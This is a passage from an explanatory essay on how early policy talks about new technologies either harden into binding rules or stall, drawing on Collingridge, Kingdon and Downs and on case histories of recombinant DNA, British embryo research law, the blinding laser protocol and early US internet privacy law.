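# Governing a technology before it is deployed: why early talks become rules or stall

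## What an early window is, and how rules harden

An early window is the period when officials are already discussing a technology but its use is not yet widespread or entrenched, so a rule would disturb few businesses and habits. Ministers may commission a report, and a campaign may form. Talks harden when they lead to a law or treaty that binds people and that somebody enforces. Some windows instead end with a report, a voluntary code and plans for another meeting. An effort has stalled when several years pass with no movement towards rules while the meetings, reports or campaigns continue.

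Three debates between 1975 and 1998 ended in rules. Later debates have had more mixed results. They covered the early internet, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of billionths of a metre), ocean geoengineering (altering the sea to slow climate change), solar geoengineering (reflecting sunlight to cool the planet), weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision, and general-purpose AI.

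### The Collingridge dilemma

The standard account of why early windows are hard to use comes from *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) by David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy. As Croy (1996) reconstructs the argument in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, a society has to know about a technology's harms and be able to change the technology in order to avoid them. These conditions rarely hold at the same time. Early on, change is easy but nobody knows enough about the harms to justify it. By the time the harms are plain, in Collingridge's words, "control has become costly and slow".

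His example was the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but it could not have foreseen the air pollution or the problem of lead in petrol. By the time the harms were obvious, changing the car meant changing the many other technologies that had come to depend on it.

A technology is easiest to control during the early window, when evidence of harm is weakest. Officials who want a rule have no victims to point to, and the firms that would bear its cost can truthfully call the harm speculative, so talks can stall even when everyone acts in good faith.

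Collingridge thought control was still possible, though people who cite his dilemma often leave this out. He put little faith in better forecasting because he thought decisions about a new technology are made under ignorance, meaning that people cannot even list the possible outcomes, let alone attach probabilities to them. He advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, where people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and undo it before it does much damage. He regarded this as equivalent to choosing systems that are easy to control and to keeping future options open.

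Genus and Stirling explain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that Collingridge's advice favours options with low fixed costs, and many small units over a few large ones, even if that loses some economies of scale. Collingridge criticised nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle on these grounds, because long lead times and specialised infrastructure made errors in them expensive to reverse. He also thought that competition and expert dogmatism make correction harder, because rivals race to improve the same design and stop looking at alternatives, and experts with a stake in a technology shield it from criticism.

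Croy objects that the remedy is limited by the same ignorance as the problem. Making a technology easy to correct costs money, and somebody has to decide how much to spend. If nobody in 1908 could foresee what cars would do to the air, nobody could estimate the cost of monitoring it either. Total ignorance would give no reason to prefer the correctable path over any other. But Croy denies that ignorance is total. Prediction improves by degrees, and a forecaster in 1990 could predict far more about the electric car than one in 1908 could about the petrol car. He would therefore settle for a weaker rule, that some of the options under development should always be correctable.

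The dilemma is also more severe for some technologies than for others. Edward Parson, an environmental lawyer, argues this in *Social Control of Technological Risks* (2016), treating knowledge and control as two conditions that vary separately. If a new machine emits an old pollutant, its harms are fairly predictable even though the machine is not. Civil aviation and nuclear power are harder to analyse, but a small number of competent operators run them and almost everyone accepts strict safety rules. Collingridge considered nuclear power the clearest instance of his dilemma, but Parson counts it among the successes, with caveats about waste and weapons material. If the research itself is dangerous, funders can stop paying for it.

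Parson expects the worst trouble where science has only just identified the mechanism of harm, where the harm depends on how people respond to the technology, or where one name, such as nanotechnology, artificial intelligence or climate engineering, covers many loosely related things. A rule that defines its scope by such a name is likely to cover harmless activities and miss dangerous ones.

### Anticipatory governance and the pacing problem

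One answer to Collingridge is to build the ability to steer a technology before anyone knows where it will be needed. David Guston, a political scientist at Arizona State University, calls this anticipatory governance. *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (Guston, 2010) defines it as a capacity, spread throughout society, to act on many kinds of input to manage emerging technologies "while such management is still possible".

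Guston distinguishes anticipation from prediction. Foresight, the first of his three activities, means writing several plausible futures and arguing about them, without having to guess the right one. Engagement is a two-way exchange between researchers and the public, and integration has social scientists work alongside laboratory scientists. His centre tried all three on nanotechnology. It held a scenario workshop with a laboratory designing a table-top device to detect disease before symptoms appear, and some of the researchers changed the focus of their work as a result.

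Guston's idea of governance is wider than government. Between simply going ahead with a technology and banning it, he lists many options, including licences, liability, treaties, codes of conduct, education and protest. Adaptable regulation is likewise only one of five elements in the OECD's *Framework for Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies*. Anticipatory governance can therefore succeed on its own terms without producing any binding rules. Verma and Williams (2025), in *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector*, observe that its applications to self-driving cars, carbon sequestration and similar technologies were one-off exercises in public engagement, with no wider system of governance around them. Guston's *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014) responds to more basic criticisms, that nanotechnology was too indistinct to govern and that the public was too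 unfamiliar with it to contribute.

The pacing problem is that oversight falls behind technology. Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011), in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, describe two trends that widen the gap: science and technology have accelerated, while the bodies that oversee them have slowed down. This differs from Collingridge's problem because a legislature may understand a harm and still take so many years to act that the product has changed by the time the law arrives. Thierer (2022), in *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium*, adds that by the time members of the US Congress begin to understand one technology, another has displaced it from their short legislative calendar.

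### How issues gain and lose attention

Lawmakers can deal with only a few matters at once, so a technology also has to compete for their time. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the American political scientist John Kingdon described three largely independent streams: problems that people have come to regard as the government's business; proposals, which specialists redraft for years, often with no particular problem in view; and politics, which includes elections, changes of personnel and the national mood. A policy window opens, usually briefly, when the three meet, and advocates who have a proposal ready can then push it through. A problem without a workable solution may never come up for decision, however much public attention it attracts.

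An early window can last decades, depending on the state of the technology, while Kingdon's window depends on the state of politics and may last only months. For a rule to harden early, Kingdon's window has to open while the early window is still open. That is unlikely with a new technology, which has done no visible harm, so the stream of problems is nearly empty. A focusing event, meaning a sudden and visible harm that pushes an issue up the agenda, can change this, but such events tend to come after wide use has begun.

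Anthony Downs gave a gloomier account in a 1972 article on the politics of ecology. His issue-attention cycle begins with a problem that few people notice, followed by "alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm." Then people realise how much significant progress would cost, interest gradually declines, and the issue settles into a "post-problem" stage in which it gets occasional bursts of attention. If Downs is right, public concern normally fades, and no special explanation is needed when a technology drops out of the news.

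Governments may keep acting on an issue after attention to it fades. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested this idea on the US federal government. They coded, by policy area, 2,071 events between March 1933 and July 1982 in which the government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Nearly every area had a clear peak decade. Across the five areas in which they compared the periods before and after the peak, activity averaged 66 per cent higher afterwards. That figure deserves some caution because it leaves out housing, which peaked in the 1940s and, according to their table, was about as active per decade after the peak as before it. Counting agencies is also only a rough way of counting rules.

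More broadly, they found that organisational activity peaked with public concern or just after it, and that what government had set up by then tended to outlast the interest that prompted it. A fall in attention is therefore separate from a failure to produce rules. An issue can disappear from the newspapers because a dull but effective agency now handles it. Conferences can also continue, with growing attendance, without producing a text. There are several rival explanations for this second pattern, and choosing between them requires comparing cases.

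### Soft law, hard law and the stages between

Hard law consists of statutes, regulations and treaties, which create legal obligations. Soft law consists of principles, codes, guidelines and voluntary programmes, which do not. Thierer's inventory of soft law also includes technical standards, private certification and "sandboxes", in which firms try out products under relaxed rules and official supervision. The two kinds often work together. A firm that ignores a voluntary code may still face a product liability suit, and legislators can combine both kinds in one scheme. Chatham House's *Can global technology governance anticipate the future?* (2021) cites the European Union's proposals on online platforms, which combined codes of conduct with legal transparency duties.

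Between the first meeting and an enforced rule there are several resting places, and a five-point scale separates them.

| Stage | What exists |
|---|---|
| 0 | Talks only |
| 1 | An agreed non-binding text, or a voluntary scheme |
| 2 | A binding text that a legislature or conference has adopted |
| 3 | A binding text in force |
| 4 | A rule that officials apply and enforce |

Suppose a laboratory invents a powder that turns river water solid for a day, so that lorries can drive across. A firm hopes to sell it first on a river shared by eight countries. Their environment ministers put the powder on the agenda of their yearly meeting and ask hydrologists for a report. This is stage 0, however good the report is. Two years later the ministers endorse guidelines under which users should warn towns downstream before they pour the powder, and the firm signs up. This is stage 1, where a text exists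 but ignoring it breaks no law.

The ministers next adopt a treaty that requires a permit for each crossing and enters into force once five states have ratified it, that is, formally accepted it at home. The powder is at stage 2 when the treaty is signed. It reaches stage 3 when the fifth state ratifies, though only for those five states. It reaches stage 4 when an inspector refuses a permit or a court fines a haulier who poured without one.

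If only three states ratify, and six years of well-attended conferences follow, the effort has stalled at stage 2. A case can also be at two stages at once. One of the eight countries might pass and enforce its own statute while the treaty waits for ratifications, or the treaty might cover commercial crossings and exempt armies. A stage therefore has to describe a particular rule, in a particular place, for a particular use.

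A higher stage does not necessarily mean a better rule. Guidelines that every haulier follows may protect the downstream towns more than a permit system with no inspectors. Still, many specialists regard the last step as decisive. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, surveyed 29 experts on European AI policy over two rounds in 2024. The experts broadly agreed that whether the rules last will depend more on implementation and enforcement than on scope or technical detail. The survey measured opinions about a young law, not the law's results, and industry was barely represented on the panel.

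### The quarrel over premature rules

Thierer, writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues against hardening early talks into rules. Lawmakers, he says, write rules for the technology in front of them and seldom return to them, so bad rules stay in place. He calls this pattern "build-and-freeze" and cites a 2017 survey by the consultancy Deloitte, according to which 68 per cent of US federal regulations had never been updated and another 17 per cent had been updated once. In his view soft law, which people can revise as they learn, is the best substitute available now that Congress cannot keep up. He accepts formal regulation, and perhaps even prohibition, for harms that are, among other things, highly probable, irreversible or catastrophic.

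The main reply, in Parson's article, is that the benefits of an innovation are usually immediate and go to identifiable people, while its harms are delayed and spread over everyone. With each year of waiting, the number of firms and customers with something to lose from a rule therefore grows much faster than the number of people who will fight for one. Late rules can still succeed. Governments let millions of dirty cars onto the road and then cleaned them up, and Parson thinks that advocates of control often lose the first round or two and win later. But this works only where the environment can withstand the delay without sudden collapse or irreversible damage.

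The two are closer on that point than they look, since Thierer's exception covers much the same ground. But it is hard to know in time which technologies fall under it. Collingridge thought people could not tell in the early years whether a harm was probable or irreversible, so for a really new technology, a policy of waiting unless the danger is clear may mean waiting in every case.

Parson would act earlier and make the rules adjustable, with technical agencies free to tighten, loosen or redraw them as evidence comes in. This is close to Collingridge's advice, and Parson admits its drawbacks, which are that power moves from elected bodies to experts and regulated firms may have less recourse. Thierer's figures raise a doubt about the proposal, because if officials hardly ever revise the rules they already have, a rule that is adjustable on paper may in practice stay as fixed as any other.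 The Deloitte survey cannot settle this, because it counts regulations that nobody has updated without separating those that needed updating from those that still worked.

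## Three early debates that became rules, 1975–1998

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research, issued rules on recombinant DNA in 1976 and had published five revised versions by 1982, so at least one early rule changed after it was issued. Britain's 1990 law on embryo research and the 1995 treaty protocol on blinding laser weapons also grew out of talks that began before the technology was in wide use. NIH needed no new law, while Parliament took six years to act on the advice of its committee of inquiry. The laser ban made almost no progress for twenty years, and then governments agreed on the text in under three weeks.

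### Recombinant DNA

By the early 1970s biologists could cut DNA at specific points and splice together pieces from different organisms. The resulting recombinant DNA multiplied when they put it into a bacterium. The bacterium they used most, *E. coli*, lives in the human gut, and some biologists feared they might accidentally create a new disease. In June 1973 participants at a research conference in New Hampshire voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to study the risk, and the academy appointed a panel under the biochemist Paul Berg.

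The panel, which included Berg and Baltimore, published its answer, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, in *Science* in July 1974. It asked biologists to postpone two types of experiment until somebody had evaluated the hazards: giving bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and splicing in DNA from animal viruses. The eleven signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had helped invent the technique. The panel also called for an international conference and asked NIH to set up an advisory committee, which NIH did that October.

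The conference met at Asilomar, in California, from 24 to 27 February 1975. On the last day, participants voted by show of hands on a statement the organisers had drafted the day before. An overwhelming majority agreed that most recombinant DNA work could go ahead if researchers contained it properly. *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) then set out four levels of containment to match four levels of estimated risk.

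| Level | Experiments | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards that researchers can assess and expect to be slight | Laboratory coats; no eating, drinking or smoking |
| Low | New organisms that should be no more harmful or harder to treat | No pipetting by mouth; access for laboratory staff only; safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols |
| Moderate | A real chance of producing a harmful organism | Gloves, filtered vacuum lines, air pressure below that outside, and host bacteria that grow poorly elsewhere |
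| High | Possible severe harm to people or the environment | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treatment of waste air and water, and rigorously tested hosts |

The organisers regarded weakened bacteria, unable to survive outside the laboratory, as the most important barrier, ahead of physical containment. They wanted some experiments postponed, such as cloning toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. They expected some of their estimates to be wrong, and wanted the standards to start high and change as knowledge improved.

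Donald Fredrickson, the director of NIH, turned these principles into guidelines, which he released on 23 June 1976. They graded physical containment from P1, an ordinary laboratory, to P4, where staff worked in full protective clothing. The official notice, *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*, described the conditions as stricter than those of Asilomar.

The guidelines were not law and at first bound only researchers with NIH money, according to Johnson (1982) in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress. The other federal agencies involved in such research then agreed to require compliance from everyone they funded. Scientists complied partly from professional duty and partly for fear of losing their grants, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. Johnson describes private firms'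 compliance as voluntary, whereas the library's historians write that federal agencies compelled it. Johnson's account is probably more accurate, because in 1980 a senator was still proposing a bill to make firms outside the guidelines notify the government of their work.

For a while, Congress seemed likely to replace the guidelines with something harsher. Members introduced at least twelve bills between 1976 and 1979, with proposals ranging from licensing laboratories to stopping all the research until someone had assessed the risk. Two major bills got through committee, but neither reached the floor. Some members wanted heavy penalties, while others trusted the scientists or preferred to leave the matter to local government. Cambridge, Massachusetts, had already acted. Time's *Doomsday* reported in 1977 that Harvard and MIT had agreed to halt P3 work while a citizens' board studied it,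 and that the city council had then let it resume under rules slightly stricter than NIH's.

Scientists also lobbied against the legislation. In June 1977, 137 delegates to a research conference signed a letter to Congress opposing Senator Edward Kennedy's bill, according to *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason* that had little sympathy for the bill. By the spring of 1977, Berg and Cohen had decided they had greatly overstated the danger.

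The guidelines survived the collapse of the bills because they had never needed a vote. One agency director could issue them, and the scientists best placed to resist had asked for them. Those scientists also had reason to fear the alternative, a national statute or differing city ordinances. Fredrickson preferred guidelines because he could revise them more easily than regulations. Thierer makes a similar case for soft law.

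He and his successors revised them, mostly to make them less strict. The version of December 1978 included a procedure for future changes. In 1980 NIH lowered the containment requirements for much of the work with *E. coli* K-12, the laboratory strain used in about 80 per cent of studies, and in July 1981 it exempted research with that strain. In April 1981 the advisory committee had discussed a proposal from David Baltimore, one of the Asilomar organisers, and a colleague to make the guidelines a voluntary code. The committee did not adopt it, and in February 1982 it voted 17 to 3 for a version that kept the rules mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

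The guidelines were still in force when NIH published a draft replacement on 19 August 2026, according to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*. The final version is due that autumn (NIH, 2026). For federally funded laboratories, the rules reached stage 4 because local committees review experiments and NIH can withdraw funding. Firms without federal money stayed at stage 1 unless a state or city passed its own ordinance.

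Critics often describe Asilomar as a narrow meeting that scientists ran for themselves, and the organisers' account largely supports this. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues count 155 participants, including 21 journalists, in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*. They invited people who were doing or planning recombinant DNA research, along with experts on its hazards, and did not seek official government representatives. Four of the five subjects on the programme were scientific, and the fifth combined ethics and law. The organisers asked the academy to keep the conference tapes and forbid anyone to copy them. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected to NIH's role because the agency that paid for most of the research would also police it.

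The narrow scope probably made it easier to agree in four days. It also left out questions that came back in Cambridge and in Congress, where some opponents objected on ethical grounds to altering DNA at all. In 1978 the health secretary had the advisory committee add lay members. Fredrickson accepted this with reservations and later concluded that it had eased the political tension.

The National Library of Medicine notes that three decades of research did not accidentally cause a new epidemic. That record fits equally well with effective rules or a hazard that was small from the start.

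### Embryo research in Britain

In 1978, doctors in England delivered the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), the joining of egg and sperm outside the body. IVF made it possible to study human embryos in a dish, but no statute covered such research. In July 1982 the government set up a committee of inquiry under the philosopher Mary Warnock, which made 63 recommendations in its report two years later. According to the Progress Educational Trust's *How did we get here*, the committee wanted some legal protection for embryos, legislation instead of guidance, and a statutory body to license fertility treatment and embryo research.

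The committee also proposed that nobody should keep a living embryo for research beyond 14 days after fertilisation. At about that point a band of cells called the primitive streak forms, which the committee took to mark the beginning of an individual's development. People who believed an embryo was a person from conception could not accept this reasoning, but a limit in days is easy to write into law and an inspector can check it.

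Parliament acted almost at once on the part of the report about commercial surrogacy, in which an agency arranges for a woman to carry a child for others. MPs of all parties disliked the practice, and the Surrogacy Arrangements Act 1985 banned the agencies and their advertising. A speaker in Hansard (1988), the official record of Parliament, attributed the speed to a clear early consensus. There was no such consensus on embryo research, which the same report covered.

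Enoch Powell, a veteran right-wing MP, tried to settle the question with a ban, the Unborn Children (Protection) Bill. The Progress Educational Trust, which grew out of the campaign against the bill, says it would have ended embryo research and perhaps IVF. On the morning of the Commons debate, 15 February 1985, an MP presented a petition from more than a thousand Kettering constituents who held that a newly fertilised embryo was a human being, as Hansard's *House Of Commons* (1985) records. The bill passed its second reading, the vote on its general principle, with a majority of 172, according to the Weekly Worker's *In the footsteps of Enoch Powell and David Alton*.

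Powell's bill had enough votes to pass, but its opponents talked until the time for debate ran out. It was a private member's bill, introduced by a backbencher without government sponsorship, and such bills get only a few hours. Only the government could have provided more. As The Spectator's *Save Life and the Bill* (1985) reported, the Leader of the House and the Chief Whip had voted for the bill, but most of the cabinet had abstained, and ministers were not united enough to rescue it. Britain therefore came close in 1985 to a hard rule, much stricter than the committee had proposed.

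The delay gave researchers five years to organise. In 1985 the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a voluntary licensing authority, which put Britain at stage 1. In April 1990 a speaker in the Commons said that cloning people or creating human-animal hybrids was still legal, and credited scientists with preventing it by showing restraint and following the authority's guidelines (Hansard). Scientists and clinicians meanwhile lobbied MPs through the Progress campaign. They could also point to a medical benefit, because a test on a few cells could show whether an embryo carried a genetic disease. Yovich (2011), in *The politics of human embryo research and the motivation to achieve PGD*, argues that the politics of the debate sped up the development of this test.

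Four days before the decisive vote, the MP Ann Winterton, who opposed the research, put down a motion, *Human Fertilisation And Embryology Bill* (1990), disputing press reports that a ban would stop the testing. The government had introduced its own bill, and on 23 April 1990 it gave the Commons a choice between banning embryo research and allowing it under licence. MPs chose licences, and the bill became the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990.

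Opponents of research could still have blocked the bill in 1990, but that would have left research lawful and subject only to voluntary oversight, which they liked even less. Researchers wanted a statute to protect them from another bill like Powell's. Hardly anyone of influence defended having no law, so the argument was about which law to pass.

The case reached stage 4 in 1991, when the new Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority began licensing clinics and laboratories. Regulations in 2001 added to the reasons for which scientists may study embryos, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act (1990)*.

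Parliament has not changed the 14-day limit in 36 years. In December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent ethics body, concluded that there was a strong case for extending it to at most 30 days, under strict conditions. Britain's record on revision is mixed, because ministers could widen the permitted purposes of research by regulation but the limit has stayed the same. The limit may have lasted as much because of continuing support for it as because an Act is hard to reopen.

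### Blinding laser weapons

Armies use lasers to measure distances and mark targets, and a strong enough beam burns the retina. Sweden first proposed a ban on lasers meant to blind people in 1973, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. A few governments raised the subject at two sets of talks on the laws of war between 1974 and 1980, but lacked support. US military lawyers noted this in a 1988 opinion, *United States, Memorandum of Law*, reprinted by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva body that promotes the laws of war.

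In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland tried again at an international Red Cross conference, with a draft resolution that would have declared the use of lasers against people illegal. A few states with an interest in the weapons opposed it. Doswald-Beck, an ICRC lawyer who took part in the later negotiations, recalls in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996) that most other governments thought such weapons were science fiction. The conference only appealed to governments to take care when they developed new weapons.

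The ICRC then held four meetings with laser engineers, eye doctors, psychologists and lawyers between 1989 and 1991. One meeting studied battle injuries, because opponents of a ban argued that a soldier was better off blind than dead. At the last meeting, most participants favoured a new protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Governments still did nothing. Many officials accepted limits on harm to civilians but doubted that the law should restrict what soldiers did to one another in battle.

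The opportunity to negotiate on lasers arose from the outcry over landmines, which led France to ask in 1993 for a conference to review the CCW. Doswald-Beck credits persistent Swedish pressure with getting a broader clause into the mandate. The clause allowed the preparatory experts to consider proposals on "existing or future Protocols" once they had made progress on mines, though it did not mention lasers. In Kingdon's terms, landmines opened the policy window and Sweden had a proposal ready.

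By January 1995, 25 states supported a laser protocol and only the United States openly opposed one. But the conference was likely to work by consensus, which would let any single state block the text, including China, whose position nobody knew.

Several events influenced the US government that year. At an arms fair in the spring, the Chinese company Norinco exhibited a portable laser with a leaflet advertising its power to injure an enemy's eyes. The US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could burn a retina from 3,000 feet. These products ended much of the indifference among governments that had thought such weapons were a distant prospect. In May, Human Rights Watch published details of ten American programmes, and at the end of July, 51 members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary, William Perry, in support of a ban.

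On 1 September 1995 US Defense Secretary William Perry announced that the Department of Defense prohibited lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision" and would support negotiations. The day before, the army had awarded a contract for fifty rifle-mounted lasers. Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) read the wording as an attempt to protect every existing American programme. That suspicion was overstated for at least one programme, because on 5 October, during the conference, the Pentagon ordered the army to end work on the rifle-mounted lasers.

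The conference opened in Vienna on 25 September. The German diplomat who chaired the laser talks allowed them four half-days. In the first session, China said it was ready to negotiate. The United States supplied much of the language for the definition of the banned weapon. The ICRC then pressed delegates to make clear that the ban covers a weapon even if blinding is only one of its functions. Britain and the United States worried that soldiers who blinded someone by accident with a range-finder might face war crimes charges, so the negotiators placed the duty to take precautions on states. The conference adopted the text as Protocol IV on 13 October.

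Article 1 prohibits the use of laser weapons specifically designed to permanently blind the naked eye, or an eye behind glasses or contact lenses, and forbids states to transfer such weapons to anyone. Article 2 requires armed forces to take feasible precautions, including training, when they use other lasers. Article 3 exempts blindness that is a side effect of legitimate military use, including use against optical equipment. Article 4 defines permanent blindness as an irreversible and seriously disabling loss of sight, equivalent to visual acuity worse than 20/200.

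Ten states wanted to ban production as well, but four objected that this would need verification, which there was no time to negotiate. States may therefore still make and stockpile the weapons. They may also use lasers that dazzle temporarily, destroy sensors or kill.

The position of a soldier looking through binoculars is less clear. Human Rights Watch pointed out that binoculars would concentrate the beam on the eye, and Doswald-Beck argued that deliberately blinding such a soldier could hardly count as a side effect. A 1997 letter to the trade magazine Military & Aerospace Electronics, *Don't hinder development of laser countermeasures*, maintained that no international law explicitly banned anti-personnel lasers in general and that the United States still considered them lawful.

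Protocol IV entered into force in July 1998, after twenty states had accepted it. The Acronym Institute's list of these states at the time included France, Germany and Sweden but neither China nor Russia. The protocol has no inspectors, and the conference ran out of time for an Austrian proposal that parties consult one another about compliance problems. It therefore stands at stage 3, although states appear to have observed it. Crootof (2015) writes in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* that no state has ever used permanently blinding lasers in armed conflict. This is less certain for the years before the ban, since US military intelligence thought it highly probable that lasers had injured eyes in the Iran–Iraq war.

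### The quarrel over the laser precedent

Campaigners against autonomous weapons often cite Protocol IV as proof that states can ban a weapon before they use it, but Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, thinks it proves little because armies gave up almost nothing. She draws on her own study of past weapons bans and a similar one by Sean Watts to list twelve conditions that help a ban succeed. For example, it helps if the weapon is ineffective, if armies have not yet adopted it and have another way to do the same job, and if the ban is clear and narrow. Blinding lasers met many of these conditions. A dazzling laser could often serve the same military purpose, and states knew exactly what they were giving up. Crootof thinks only one of the twelve, an active campaign by civil society, clearly favours a ban on autonomous weapons.

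Human Rights Watch takes the opposite view in *Precedent for Preemption*, a 2015 memorandum to CCW delegates, but its earlier research supports part of Crootof's case. In 1995, after interviewing people in the American laser programmes, it concluded that the weapons had very limited military use. By some estimates the United States had spent over $400 million without fully fielding a single system.

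Still, agreeing to the protocol meant giving something up. The US Army planned about 2,500 units in its rifle programme, at a cost of $275 million, and the United States resisted the protocol until weeks before the conference. It agreed after politicians and campaigners made the programme embarrassing, and the terms let it keep the lasers it valued most.

In its 2015 memorandum, Human Rights Watch adds a motive missing from Crootof's list, the fear that blinding lasers would spread. Experts at the ICRC meetings expected the advanced armies to keep the weapons to themselves for twenty or thirty years at most, and governments came to think they would be safer if nobody had them. Human Rights Watch grants that autonomous weapons might transform warfare in a way blinding lasers would not have, and sees this as a stronger reason for a ban. Crootof thinks this difference is why states will refuse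 one. Both could be right, because Human Rights Watch is mainly arguing about what states ought to want and Crootof about what they will accept. The laser case is more relevant to Crootof's question.

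## Early internet governance, 1993–2025

The early window for governing the commercial internet opened in about 1993, when Mosaic, the first widely used web browser, came out and the US National Science Foundation was still paying for the network's main backbone. Most governments had ignored blinding lasers for two decades, but the US government followed the internet closely and chose to leave online business mostly alone. Some binding rules still appeared. Congress passed a law on children's data, the European Union (EU) passed one on personal data in general, and a non-profit corporation in California began to govern internet names through contracts.

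### The 1997 Framework

On 1 July 1997 the White House published *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, which 18 federal agencies had prepared under Ira Magaziner, a senior adviser to President Bill Clinton. According to the law firm Wiley, Rein & Fielding (1997), Magaziner described it as a commitment by government not to act. Clinton directed federal agencies to follow its principles. The first was that the private sector must lead. *The Wilson Quarterly* recalled that few people at the time found this remarkable, because market-led development already seemed the obvious course.

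Magaziner's team accepted that public money had helped start the internet but credited private firms with its expansion. They expected any rule tied to a particular technology to be out of date by the time it passed, and they used this pacing problem as a reason for government to stay out. They also thought laws written for telephones and broadcasting suited the internet badly, and feared that conflicting national rules on tax, licences and content would discourage companies from selling abroad.

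The administration wanted early action on one issue, tariffs. It asked governments to declare the internet a tariff-free zone quickly, "before vested interests form to protect those tariffs". The reasoning is similar to Collingridge's, which people usually cite in support of early control, but here it supported an early promise not to impose tariffs. In 1998 members of the World Trade Organization agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, and they kept renewing the agreement for more than 25 years.

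The administration did support some legal measures, namely uniform rules on electronic contracts, action against fraud, and ratification of two copyright treaties that governments had concluded in December 1996. Congress wrote those treaties into US law in October 1998, giving copyright owners binding law within two years.

On privacy, the administration backed industry codes of conduct but threatened to reconsider if they failed. It was most worried about websites that collected information from children, and it warned that government might have to act if industry did not deal with this promptly.

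### The 1998 survey and the children's privacy act

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, set out to determine whether self-regulation worked. It could punish a website for breaking its published promises but could not require it to make any. A site with no privacy policy was therefore legally safer than one with a careless policy.

FTC staff judged websites by principles that dated back to a 1973 US government report. Under these principles, a business should tell people what it does with their data (notice), let them refuse further uses (choice), let them see and correct their records (access), and protect the data (security).

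In March 1998, 40 FTC staff members spent two weeks examining more than 1,400 websites, and the agency announced the results in June. In a sample of 674 sites meant to represent US commercial sites in general, 92 per cent collected personal information, 14 per cent gave any notice of what they did with it, and about 2 per cent had a full privacy policy. Of 212 sites aimed at children, 89 per cent collected information from them and fewer than 10 per cent gave parents any control over it.

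The five commissioners voted unanimously to release the report. They gave industry more time on adults' data, but told Congress in July that new government powers would be necessary unless industry had effective programmes in place by the end of the year, according to an FTC release. They wanted a law on children's data immediately. Landesberg, Levin and colleagues gave three reasons in the staff report: children lacked the judgement to consent, sites bypassed the parents who would normally supervise such dealings, and chat rooms put children in touch with strangers. An FBI investigation had found that predators were using online services to contact children. One children's site asked visitors whether they had received stocks or savings bonds as gifts, and whether their parents owned mutual funds.

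Four months after the report, Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA). It requires websites to get verifiable parental consent before collecting personal information from children under 13.

COPPA had several advantages. The evidence was recent, all the commissioners supported a law, and the FTC later quoted a senator as saying that the bill "drew heavily" on their report. Earlier campaigning also helped. The Center for Digital Democracy's *Web of Deception* page credits a 1996 report by its predecessor, the Center for Media Education, with building support at the FTC and in Congress, though the organisation may not be neutral about its own influence.

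The sponsors also narrowed the law to children under 13. The first draft covered everyone under 16, but the National Law Review reports that advocacy groups feared a parental veto would cut teenagers off from information about their health and safety. Senator Edward Markey, who helped write the law as a member of the House, said years later that he had known 13 was too young but it was the best he could do, according to IAPP, the association of privacy professionals. The narrower law barely affected the industry's main business, which was with adults.

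Finally, the bill did not need its own floor time, because Congress attached it to the huge spending act of October 1998, the sort of brief opening Kingdon described. Other internet measures passed the same way, including a temporary ban on new internet access taxes, as Cederqvist (1998), in *[US] Congress Passes Internet Bills*, reported. Another was the Child Online Protection Act, which restricted commercial material harmful to minors. Courts blocked that act on free speech grounds and it never took effect. Concern for children could get a bill through Congress, but of these two laws only COPPA, which regulated data collection, survived in court.

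COPPA reached stage 4 quickly. The FTC's detailed rule took effect in April 2000, and within a year the agency was collecting civil penalties, initially about $35,000 each. In 2019 Google and its subsidiary YouTube paid $170 million. The FTC revised the rule in 2013 and again in 2025. The age limit, which Congress put in the statute itself, has stayed at 13, much as Britain's 14-day limit on embryo research has outlasted changes to the regulations around it. COPPA 2.0, a bill to raise the age limit, has since advanced out of a House subcommittee, according to the American Action Forum's *Navigating the Tensions in Federal Child Online Legislation*.

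### The request for a general law

Industry did not meet the end-of-1998 deadline, and the FTC did not enforce it. In 1999 Georgetown University professor Mary Culnan found that many more sites were posting privacy notices, and a majority of the commissioners gave industry another year to regulate itself. The FTC then ran its own survey in February and March 2000, covering a random sample of 335 sites with at least 39,000 visitors a month and 91 of the 100 busiest sites. It reported the results in *Privacy Online* (2000).

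| Share of sites | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample: any privacy disclosure | 14% | 66% | 88% |
| Busiest sites: any privacy disclosure | 71% | 93% | 100% |
| Random sample: all four practices, at least in part | no figure | 10% | 20% |
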